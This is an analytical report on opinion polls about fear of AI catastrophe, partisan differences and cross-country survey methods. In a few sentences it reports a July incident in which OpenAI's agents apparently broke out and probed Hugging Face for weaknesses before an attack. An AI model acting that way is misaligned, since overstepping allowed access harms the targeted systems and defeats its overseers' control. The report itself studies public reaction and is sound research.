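The shared effect cancels out in the last line, so the 20-point difference must come from something that differed between the groups. The warnings may still have raised concern. The table is consistent with the warnings adding 10 points among everyone, while other influences added 9 points among liberals and subtracted 11 among conservatives. It is equally consistent with the warnings having no effect and other influences adding 19 points among liberals and subtracting 1 among conservatives.

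Liberals and conservatives began at almost the same level, so liberals did not have more room to move. Liberals may have heard more warnings or found them more convincing, but trust in scientists explains little of that, since liberals rated AI scientists only slightly higher than conservatives did in Walter and colleagues' survey. The positions of party leaders are a more likely explanation. In September, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen called on the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), while President Trump dismissed the danger. Liberals who follow politics hear a leader they trust repeat the warning, while conservatives hear a leader they trust deny it, which may roughly cancel the warning's effect.

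This cannot be the whole explanation, because both statements came at the very end of a three-year period and the parties' supporters had begun to shift much earlier. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that the two had become almost equal, at 50% and 51%. If leaders caused the split, it was probably mostly through the Trump administration's broader support for AI, which had time to affect opinion before September.

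The split looks wider or narrower depending on the question. Public First grouped people by their 2024 vote, so the two rows below from its poll show Harris and Trump voters instead of party supporters.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| Public First, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
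| Public First, 13–15 September | AI is good enough and should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The figures for the fourth row come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ too much to show that the gap widened after April, but the answers suggest that the parties' supporters disagree less over whether AI could destroy humanity than over how fast it should develop, a subject on which Trump has taken a clear position. The AP-NORC poll also found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

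Liberals may also have turned against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the poll that Fortune published, Democrats cared more than Republicans about limiting AI's environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China. Someone who dislikes AI because of data centres or its owners may give a gloomier answer to every question about it. Familiarity could also matter, since YouGov (2026) found in March 2026 that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones.

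Zaller's model can be used to test whether party leaders' messages caused the split. If they did, the split should be widest among people who follow politics closely and almost absent among people who don't. If the cause was a general dislike of AI companies or a lack of experience with the technology, the split should depend less on attention to politics.

### What else changed in these years

Even where concern rose in both parties, the warnings may not be the reason, because people's awareness that AI had become far more capable could also explain the rise. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by 7 points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who thought it was worse at giving financial advice fell by 6. In 2023, one person who rejected the CAIS statement complained to Rethink Priorities that Siri, Apple's voice assistant,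 could not even take down text messages reliably, an objection that is much less convincing now.

AI use has also grown, which could raise or lower concern. The share of Americans who use AI at least weekly rose from 32% in June 2025 to 37% in spring 2026, according to YouGov's polls. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. If using AI made people afraid, its spread would have raised concern even without the warnings. But by June 2025, about half of weekly users expected AI to benefit society and 27% expected it to do harm. Regular use may now reassure people, or optimistic people may use it more.

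Americans have become more pessimistic about the country's jobs without becoming more worried about their own. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar fear among seven in ten respondents in March. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers worried about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI was 35% in July 2023 and 36% in spring 2026. Job fears could therefore help explain why people view AI more negatively overall, but they match the rise and fall of extinction fears poorly.

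Security incidents are the hardest influence to separate from the warnings, because the two came so close together and Amodei's essay cited the July break-out. The Express Tribune carried a report on 16 September, the day *Politico* released its poll, that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Someone who became alarmed that summer might have been reacting to the scientists, the incident or both. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the spring poll of voters for The Argument, feared that only a crisis would make the issue salient. In that poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most contact with AI, so experience may persuade people when argument does not.

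### Interviewing people just before and just after a warning

Comparing polls taken months apart mixes all these influences. A better design uses a single survey that happens to be under way when an unexpected warning appears, and compares people interviewed in the few days before it with those interviewed in the few days after. AI models, jobs and party positions barely change in that time, and everyone answers the same questions in the same order. Political scientists use this approach to study sudden events such as terrorist attacks.

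Suppose a pollster had interviewed 1,600 Americans between 4 and 11 September 2026, half before Coxon's posts and half after. If 40% of the first half and 46% of the second were concerned about extinction, the difference would be 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5. A survey of this size could only just detect that effect and would miss anything much smaller.

A survey that is under way when a warning is published can show the warning's effect only if the people who answer before and after it are otherwise alike. People who answer on the first day may be older or more interested in politics than those who need three reminders. The pollster can send invitations in random daily batches and compare people by the day they were invited rather than the day they replied. The pollster can also check a question that the warning should not affect, such as opinion on hospital funding. If those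 answers shift too, the two groups probably contain different kinds of people.

Accounts of when Coxon posted differ by a day in either direction, so a careful researcher would leave out interviews from 7 to 9 September. Amodei's essay followed on the 12th, so only the 10th and 11th fall clearly between the two warnings. Public First started interviewing on the 13th, so its poll has no interviews from before either warning.

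July offered a better opportunity, because OpenAI disclosed the accident a week before the employees' letter. A survey running throughout could have measured the effect of the accident and then the additional effect of the letter. The estimate for the letter would still have depended on how quickly news of the accident was spreading or fading, but several days of interviews between the two events would have given some idea of that.

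A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, which removes the worry that the two groups of respondents differ. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 Americans from its panel in February and March 2026 and again from 16 June to 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The second round ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-out. A third round would reflect everything that had happened since the second, so it could not isolate the effect of one warning. But the change between the first two rounds would show how much opinion drifts in an ordinary few months, and a later shift would have to be larger than that to suggest that the summer's events had changed opinion.

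This design, like a national poll, measures the average effect on everyone, including people who never heard the warning. Interviews over the following weeks could show whether any rise lasted.

The same method could test whether party leaders split the public. Researchers would compare poll answers from just before and just after President Trump dismissed the September warnings. If the dismissal affected opinion, concern should fall among Republicans who follow the news and change little among Republicans who do not.

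## How concern differs between richer and poorer countries

The effect of a warning depends partly on what people already think about AI, and the six-country *Politico* poll recorded those views only in rich countries. Surveys about AI in general cover a much wider range of countries. In most of these surveys, people in lower-income countries are more hopeful about the technology, but the results conflict on whether they are also less worried.

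### More hope, but not clearly less worry

Public First polled more than 18,000 people in eight high-income and seven lower-income countries, the latter including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, in a survey reported in June by GZERO Media (2026). Just over a third of respondents listed the development of AI among their main worries when looking five years ahead, more than listed immigration or energy security. Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

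In September 2026 Gallup released results from the first 37 countries in a survey with Microsoft that will eventually cover 140. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine, only one of which is rich. Worry followed income more closely. Gallup's Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, describes high levels of worry in Western countries, and told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top.

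Pew Research Center's results look gloomier. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 high- and middle-income countries and finds concern especially widespread in the high-income ones. In the previous round, *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025), a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

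Gallup found mostly positive feelings and Pew mostly concern, but they asked different questions. Pew offers a middle answer between concern and excitement. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 37% of Americans chose this answer in a recent Pew survey, while only 9% were mainly excited. Gallup asks separately about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. Someone who feels mostly happy and slightly worried might count as positive in Gallup's survey and neutral in Pew's.

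Two long-running studies also find greater hope in poorer countries. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 22,816 adults in 31 countries in 2023, and its *AI is making the world more nervous* describes the divide between enthusiastic emerging markets and wary high-income countries as a constant. Ipsos (2026) found in its 32-country edition of June 2026 that attitudes had changed little since 2023. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on that study and several others, concludes that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic.

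The pattern reverses when people are asked about their own jobs, with more worry in poorer countries. Gallup International, which is separate from Gallup, asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026 whether they worried that AI could replace their job. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* gives the results as net scores, the percentage who were worried minus the percentage who were not. The score was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. Southeast Asia, the most optimistic region, was also the most worried about jobs, at +27.

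In 2021, Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years, as part of the World Risk Poll it conducts for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. According to the foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, 39% answered "help" and 28% "harm", with more distrust in low-income regions. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed. But the poll covered many poor countries that later surveys left out, so those surveys may be missing the distrust there.

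| Survey | Countries | Subject of the question | Pattern by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, June 2026 | 15 | Whether AI makes society better or worse | Richer countries more negative |
| Gallup, September 2026 | 37 | Feelings about AI | Positive nearly everywhere, most worry in the West |
| Pew, September 2026 | 37 | Concern and excitement | More concern in high-income countries |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | 47 | Willingness to trust AI | More trust in emerging economies |
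| Gallup International, 2025–26 | 61 | Worry about losing one's own job | More worry in poorer countries |
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | 121 | Whether AI mostly helps or harms | More distrust in low-income regions |

Hope and worry about AI can coexist. India was among the most positive countries in Public First's poll, yet its score for job worry was +40, the second highest of the 61 countries. When Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, many refused to choose between hopeful and worried, Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. One Indian woman said she was 70% one and 30% the other. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 56% of people under 35 were excited about AI and 52% were nervous, so at least 8% must have been both.

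Income is only a rough guide to concern about AI. In Pew's 2025 round, about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, nearly the same share as in the United States, while in rich South Korea only 16% were. People in Kazakhstan, which is not a high-income country, were almost as relaxed about jobs as people in Denmark. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares nine countries and finds more negative views in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States than in the other five. Some of the apparent effect of wealth may therefore come from language, media or politics that the richest English-speaking countries share.

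### Very few surveys ask about catastrophe

None of the questions in the table mentions extinction, and general concern about AI cannot be used to measure concern about extinction. A person can expect AI to improve society and still think it has a 5% chance of ending humanity, or dislike AI and find that idea absurd. In the United States, general concern held steady from 2023 while concern about extinction fell and recovered.

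Public First's poll of 15 countries came closest to this subject. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, and many respondents described situations in which AI "takes control". GZERO Media does not give the figures by country, so the fear could be equally common in Nigeria and Canada or come mainly from the eight rich countries.

The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, commissioned a poll in August 2024 of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States and four lower-income countries (South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia). The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60% of all respondents saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. It doesn't break down the AI figure by country, but even if every American respondent saw AI as a significant threat, at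 least about half of those in the lower-income countries must have agreed for the overall figure to reach 60%.

Respondents may not have been thinking of human extinction, despite the report's title. In the same poll, 81% worried about job losses from automation and 80% feared AI-driven cyberattacks, and either could count as a significant threat. Twenty-nine percent said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks. The poll is good evidence that people in these countries do not regard AI as harmless, but it provides almost no evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

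The Elders also reviewed other research and found that 79% of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause. People in China are relatively optimistic about AI, but many evidently still support strong precautions. They may do so as much because of concerns about jobs or fraud as because of concerns about catastrophe.

One of Gallup's South African test participants brought up AI catastrophe without prompting. He was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but also feared that "this thing is gonna kill us" because it knows how people think and where they are weak. A single interview cannot show how common this fear is, but it does show that the fear exists outside the West. A general question would have revealed little of this, since he could honestly have described himself as hopeful.

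Pollsters have also asked little about other specific fears. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* catalogues 161 survey questions on general feelings about AI, covering 37 countries, but only 4 on job losses across society, all from one country. Gallup's new survey covers awareness, use, feelings, expected impact and trust. If Gallup added one question about extinction, it could produce the first comparable figures for most of the world.

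### Why people in poorer countries might be more hopeful

People in lower-income countries may expect to gain more from AI. An AI tutor, for example, is more useful to someone who has no good school nearby. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, with Britain for comparison. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, and half expected it to improve their work and economic prospects within five years. Rich countries' pessimism also comes partly from an older attitude. Before the current debate about AI, Gallup found in the Wellcome Global Monitor survey that people in high-income countries were less positive about how science and technology would affect local jobs.

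People in poorer countries also fear for their incomes, which complicates this explanation. In the survey of young adults, the share concerned about AI's effect on their future earnings ranged from 32% to 50% across the lower-income countries. People could hold both views if they expect AI to improve schooling and services but doubt that their own job is safe. Gallup International suggests that economic insecurity drives the job fears, noting that worry was higher among less educated people (+1) than among more educated people (−14). But poorer countries have more people with little schooling, so some of that gap may reflect differences between countries.

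A younger population is a weaker explanation. Ipsos did find in 2023 that younger people tended to be more excited about AI and more trusting of it, and poorer countries have more young adults. The effect of this on a national average is:

difference due to age = difference in the share of young adults × gap in opinion between young and old

If 45% of adults are under 35 in a poorer country and 25% in a richer one, and young adults are 10 points more trusting than older ones, the difference in age would explain only 2 points (0.20 × 10) of the 18-point gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies. To explain the whole gap, young adults would have to be 90 points more trusting than older ones. Younger people are also not reliably less worried. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, people under 35 were both the most excited group and the most nervous.

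People in poorer countries may have heard less of the alarming debate about AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that awareness of AI rose with national income. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Gault points out that Americans had heard for months from company insiders that AI could end all life on Earth.

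Pew Research Center found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it, the opposite of what would be expected if exposure made people more worried. More time online was also associated with less concern. In Greece, Pew found that 52% of people who went online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly. Gallup likewise found more trust and less worry among frequent users of AI, though Diego-Rosell warns that the survey cannot show which causes which. In the survey of young adults, however, the heaviest users were more worried, mainly about who owns their data and how powerful AI companies are.

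Exposure to the debate also explains the general gap poorly because the gap existed before the public had heard most of the warnings. Ipsos was already calling it a constant in 2023. Exposure could still explain a gap in concern about extinction, if one exists, because people rarely get that idea from using a chatbot. But people who say they have heard "a lot about AI" may have heard about homework and office software rather than extinction.

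People with more pressing dangers, such as unreliable access to clean water, have good reason to rank AI lower and may have little attention left for it. When Gallup asked people to name their country's biggest problem, a median of 38% in low-income countries named economic issues, including the cost of food and shelter, compared with 21% in high-income countries. The latest World Risk Poll report, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026), tracks harm people have suffered from sources including water, food, work and violent crime.

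Pressing dangers can explain why people are indifferent to AI, but not why they are enthusiastic about it. The results from Egypt and Palestine suggest that hardship can even make people more worried about AI. Diego-Rosell thinks people who already live with high stress may carry some of it over to their feelings about AI, although Gallup's data cannot show how much.

Trust in institutions is a better-supported explanation. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) describes an Ipsos poll of 23,000 adults in 30 countries, in which nervousness about AI appeared to track distrust of governments' ability to regulate it. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are both the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI and the most optimistic about it. People who expect their government to control a dangerous product have less reason to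 fear it. Trust could also help explain why English-speaking countries differ from other rich ones.

The evidence is only a correlation between countries, and another factor could explain it. People who feel their country is improving may, for that reason, both trust the government and welcome AI. Some respondents may also overstate their trust in countries that punish criticism. And Southeast Asia's job fears show that people can trust regulators and still worry about things regulators might control. A survey experiment could test more directly whether trust in regulators reduces concern by telling some respondents about a credible new safety regulator and then measuring everyone's concern.

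Expected gains and trust in government probably explain more of the difference in hope than youth or lack of exposure does. No study has tested any of the five explanations against the others in the same data. There are also no figures on fear of extinction, so it is unknown whether that fear differs between richer and poorer countries.

### How the samples can mislead

Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who live in cities, have more education and use the internet often. Their views may differ greatly from those of the whole population. In India, for example, S&P Global (2026) found that 77% of respondents used generative AI tools, in a consumer survey of a kind that firms usually run online. When Pew interviewed Indians face to face in 2025, only 14% had heard a lot about AI.

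The two questions differ, because someone can use a chatbot and still say they have heard only a little about AI. The surveys are also about a year apart, and S&P Global found that use in India had grown by 16 points in a year. But neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap. If the consumer survey represented only the most connected fifth of Indian adults, and nobody else used these tools, national use would be 0.77 × 0.20, or about 15%. Both surveys could be accurate about the people they reached, even if the consumer survey, unlike the other, did not represent the whole country.

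The same problem affects the survey of young Africans and South Asians, which an international charity ran with two universities. Two-thirds of the respondents used AI every day. In Gallup's 37 countries, an average of 57% of people had never used it, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Young people use AI more, but a gap that wide suggests that the survey reached an unusually connected group. Its findings on education and income may not apply to less connected people of the same age, such as farmers.

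Online panels cannot be the only reason for the difference between rich and poor countries, because Pew also finds it using in-person interviews in India, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia and telephone interviews in most rich countries. But people may give more agreeable answers to a stranger in their home than to one on the telephone. Pew also notes that in several countries, people with less education or less internet access were less likely to answer at all. Missing answers lower the share of people who say they are concerned, so a country can appear less concerned partly because many people have no opinion.

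Pakistan's result in the Gallup International survey is an extreme case. The Express Tribune reported that only 13% of people there worried about AI taking their job, but 52% had no paid work and 26% gave no answer. The headline figure makes Pakistan look unconcerned, though more than half of the 23% who said whether they were worried said yes.

Gallup avoids asking for opinions about something people have never heard of. It first asks whether they are aware of AI, and skips the questions on use and attitudes if they are not. The typical country in its survey had 81% awareness, which leaves out about a fifth of adults. Lower awareness can change a comparison between countries, as these invented figures show:

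| | Aware of AI | Positive, among those aware | Positive, among all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Richer country | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |

Among people who know about AI, those in the poorer country are more positive, but among all adults, more are positive in the richer country. Chalfant reports that majorities in 25 countries expect AI to improve their daily lives, but this covers only people who are aware of it. The people left out have no view of AI, hostile or otherwise, until they hear about it, and a warning could be among the first things they hear.

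People who know the term "AI" may still have different things in mind. Lau and Nugroho found that participants usually took AI to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". Defining AI abstractly, as computers doing things that normally require human thought, confused people more than it helped. Gallup therefore described common uses and named tools familiar in each country. This makes the questions easier to answer, but it may lead people to think of homework and office work rather than systems that escape human control, so a poll about catastrophe would need a different description.

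Translation can also affect survey answers. English "risk" can suggest a calculated chance, as in business, or simply a danger. Hindi speakers can use *jokhim* for the first sense and *khatra*, an everyday word for danger, for the second. Using *khatra* would make the question sound more alarming and could raise the share of people who say they are worried. Researchers can reduce the problem by having a second translator put the question back into English, but this will not reveal every difference in tone. Interviews like Gallup's are more informative because participants explain what they thought the question meant.

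Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, and this tendency varies between countries. If people in one country agree more readily both that AI will bring benefits and that it is a threat, they may have stronger mixed feelings or may just be more polite. The high levels of concern in The Elders' poll, which covered several threats in turn, could partly reflect this tendency to agree.

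Pollsters can test how readily people agree with any statement by giving randomly chosen halves of the sample opposite statements. Suppose 60% of one half agree that AI threatens humanity, and 55% of the other half agree that it does not. The two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. If the figures for another country add up to only 95%, comparing the 60% with that country's figure for the same statement would exaggerate the difference in fear. Pollsters could also ask people to choose between the two statements, so that a tendency to agree would not affect the answer, though Gallup's interviews show that many people would want to choose both.

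## Whether warnings work differently in richer and poorer countries

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people in both high-income and lower-income countries to read a warning about AI catastrophe from a scientist or an executive. Hoes and Gilardi tested only Americans and Britons, and Georgiadis surveyed only Americans and Dutch people. We therefore don't know whether a warning has more effect in Nigeria than in Canada. The available evidence comes from research on related subjects.

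One recent experiment covers both income groups but doesn't test warnings. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Germany, Britain, the United States, Brazil, China, India and South Africa in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between proposals for AI regulation whose features varied at random, including whether safety or innovation came first. Overall, they chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often. The preference was strongest in the three rich countries, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was small and not statistically significant (P = 0.072).

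These results show what people want from regulation, but they don't show how a warning would change that, because everyone read the same balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before choosing and there was no comparison group. People who thought AI was riskier preferred safety more strongly, so a warning that raised perceived risk might strengthen that preference. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomise perceived risk, and people who fear AI may favour caution for other reasons.

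### Why a gap in concern is not a gap in effect

People in lower-income countries tend to be more hopeful about AI, but this doesn't reveal how they would react to a warning. An experiment in two countries would produce four averages. In this invented example, people rate their concern about an AI catastrophe from 0 to 100:

| | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 40 | 44 | +4 |
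| Poorer country | 30 | 40 | +10 |

A single regression equation describes all four averages:

outcome = *a* + *b* × warning + *c* × lower-income + *d* × warning × lower-income

"Warning" equals 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for everyone else. "Lower-income" equals 1 for people in the poorer country and 0 for people in the richer one. The letters then have simple meanings:

- *a* is average concern in the richer country without a warning (40).
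- *b* is the warning's effect in the richer country (44 − 40 = 4).
- *c* is the gap in concern between the countries without a warning (30 − 40 = −10).
- *d* is the difference between the warning's effects in the two countries (10 − 4 = 6).

Only *d* measures whether warnings work differently. If it is positive, the warning has a larger effect in the poorer country. Polls that compare countries estimate something like *c*, which is very little help in estimating *d*. With the same 10-point gap in concern, *d* would be 0 if the people who read the warning in the poorer country averaged 34, and −4 if they averaged 30.

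Differences in how people answer surveys can distort *c* without affecting *d*. For example, a stronger tendency to agree with pollsters raises both averages in the poorer country and leaves the effect the same. A more serious problem arises if people in the poorer country avoid the ends of the scale. A change of opinion that would add 10 points in the richer country might then add only 7 in the poorer one, making *d* too low.

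Even a precise estimate of *d* would not show that income causes the difference. Researchers can randomise who reads the warning but not where people live, and richer and poorer countries also differ in their schools, media and politics.

### How large a test would have to be

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in each of two countries and show the warning to half of them. They measure the answers in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then:

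one country's effect: √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.06

difference between the two countries: √(0.063² + 0.063²) ≈ 0.09

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance threshold only if the true difference were at least 0.25, about 2.8 times the standard error. It would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about one time in five, and raising that to 80% would take about 6,300 people per country.

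A difference of 0.25 is very large for this subject. The existential headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised ratings by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation of those ratings was about one point, a study of this size could reliably detect a difference between countries only if the headlines had their full effect in one country and none in the other.

Finding a significant effect in only one of two countries also does not show that the effect differs between them. With 1,000 people in each country, an effect of 0.15 would be significant and an effect of 0.10 would not, but the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

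A claim about income needs many countries as well as many people. Countries with similar incomes may react differently to the same warning, and interviewing more people in each does not remove that variation. Suppose the true effects among countries in the same income group have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the difference between the income groups is then:

√(2 × (0.10² + *s*²) ÷ *k*)

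Here *k* is the number of countries in each group, and *s* is the standard error of the effect in one country. The table compares two ways to use 20,000 interviews.

| Design | Difference it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 2 countries with 10,000 people each | about 0.40 |
| 20 countries with 1,000 people each | about 0.15 |

### How much effects vary between countries

The effects of messages about AI can differ widely even among rich countries. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested messages about AI and work on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician or, in the control group, nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted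 higher productivity and new jobs, and the third combined both views. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and could choose one of three petitions to sign. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

| Statement and outcome | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: wants politicians to intervene | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |
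| Pessimistic: mentions job losses as an argument | +11.5 | +7.0 | +17.3 |
| Pessimistic: chooses the pessimistic petition | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Optimistic: chooses no petition | +5.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 |

Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between the countries. But the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 8.1 points more in Italy than in Germany, with a margin of error of about 6 points, calculated from the published standard errors. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but a few could easily arise across three pairs of countries and many outcomes. The mixed statement produced almost the same gap, 8.2 points, but this only partly confirms the result because both calculations use the same control groups.

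The ranking of the countries also depends on the outcome measured. Italians reacted most strongly on the question about intervention, but only Americans became significantly less willing to sign a petition after reading the optimistic statement. All three countries are rich, so something other than national income must explain Germany's weaker response in the first row. If Germany had been a lower-income country, someone could have used the same gap to argue that warnings have less effect in poorer countries.

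The comparison with warnings of catastrophe is loose because the statement was about job loss, a more familiar danger than extinction, and came from a politician rather than a scientist. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they probably understood it better than most people understand a news story.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, a follow-up that the experiments on extinction warnings lacked. By then, demand for intervention no longer differed between the groups. But with about 750 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so half of the original overall effect of 6.7 points could have persisted undetected.

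The best evidence from poorer countries comes from research on climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. The first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. The second also read that 88% call it a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers told participants that they would see a random statement from the media, then asked them about a science fiction film before returning to the climate.

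The 97% message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations, belief in human causation by 0.10 and worry by 0.05. It raised support for public action by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. The message increased perceived agreement in every country, though by different amounts. The main analysis found no sign that the message's effects on worry or support varied between countries.

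That result offers limited reassurance, because in a separate estimate the standard deviation of the effect on worry between countries could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.21, and the upper end is four times the average effect. Većkalov and colleagues tested two cultural differences between countries but not income, and warn that they had too few countries for such tests.

Twelve of the 27 countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Indonesia, were lower-income, and they had a total of about 3,900 participants. Even at best, comparing these participants with the other 6,600 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more, nearly three times the message's overall effect on worry.

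The participants may also have resembled one another more than the populations of their countries do. Većkalov and colleagues recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists, and 68% of participants had a university degree. India contributed only 166 people, 83% of them graduates and nearly all from cities. Educated people's views can differ from those of the wider public. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in the earlier national poll.

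### Reasons to expect larger effects in lower-income countries

A single message should change people's views more when they have heard little about the subject. Suppose someone's estimate of AI risk is the simple average of every estimate they have heard. If they have heard one estimate of 10%, hearing a scientist put the risk at 30% raises their own estimate to 20%. If they have already heard nine estimates averaging 10%, it raises their estimate only to 12%.

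The climate experiment fits this pattern. The message raised perceived agreement most among people who said they had not been familiar with it and those whose first estimates were lowest. Chinese participants' first estimates averaged 76%, compared with 90% for Germans, which left the Chinese much more room to move towards the true figure. The researchers asked about familiarity only after showing the message, which could have affected what people remembered knowing beforehand. But newcomers to the arguments also changed their minds most at the Harvard event on AI.

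Climate scientists agree almost unanimously, whereas AI researchers don't, so the comparison between them doesn't hold for messages that report how many experts are worried. The same figure could raise concern in a country where people had underestimated the share of worried experts, and lower it where they had overestimated it. To predict the effect, researchers would need to know what people in each country already assume about expert opinion.

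Hopeful people may also have more to learn from a pessimistic message. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses, and most of this effect came from those who began as optimists. If warnings about catastrophe work the same way, they could have more effect in hopeful countries such as India and Nigeria. But people can be hopeful about AI's benefits and still think it could cause a disaster. People without firm opinions also aren't always easier to mobilise. In the same experiment, they accounted for the fall in willingness to sign petitions after participants read a statement.

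People in lower-income countries have probably been less exposed to the debate, since far fewer say they have heard a lot about AI. They may also have heard about different dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage in the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, India and South Africa, and finds that the media prioritize different AI risks in different countries. If Indian newspapers have covered fraud more than extinction, for example, an Indian reader could know a lot about AI and still find an extinction warning new.

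Novelty can also make a warning harder to follow. Someone who has never used a chatbot may not see how software could escape its developers' control and may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Warnings might therefore have the largest effect on people who know what AI is but have not heard the argument about extinction, rather than on those who know least.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

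The best-known people who warn about AI work in the United States, Canada or Britain. A listener in Kenya or Indonesia may know nothing about them, or suspect that they care mainly about their own countries. The largest recent survey found little evidence that distrust of scientists is more common in poorer countries, which would have been another reason to expect warnings to work less well there.

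*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Earlier studies had found less trust in Latin America and Africa, but this one found no such clear pattern. Most respondents (83%) wanted scientists to communicate with the public, and support was especially strong in African countries.

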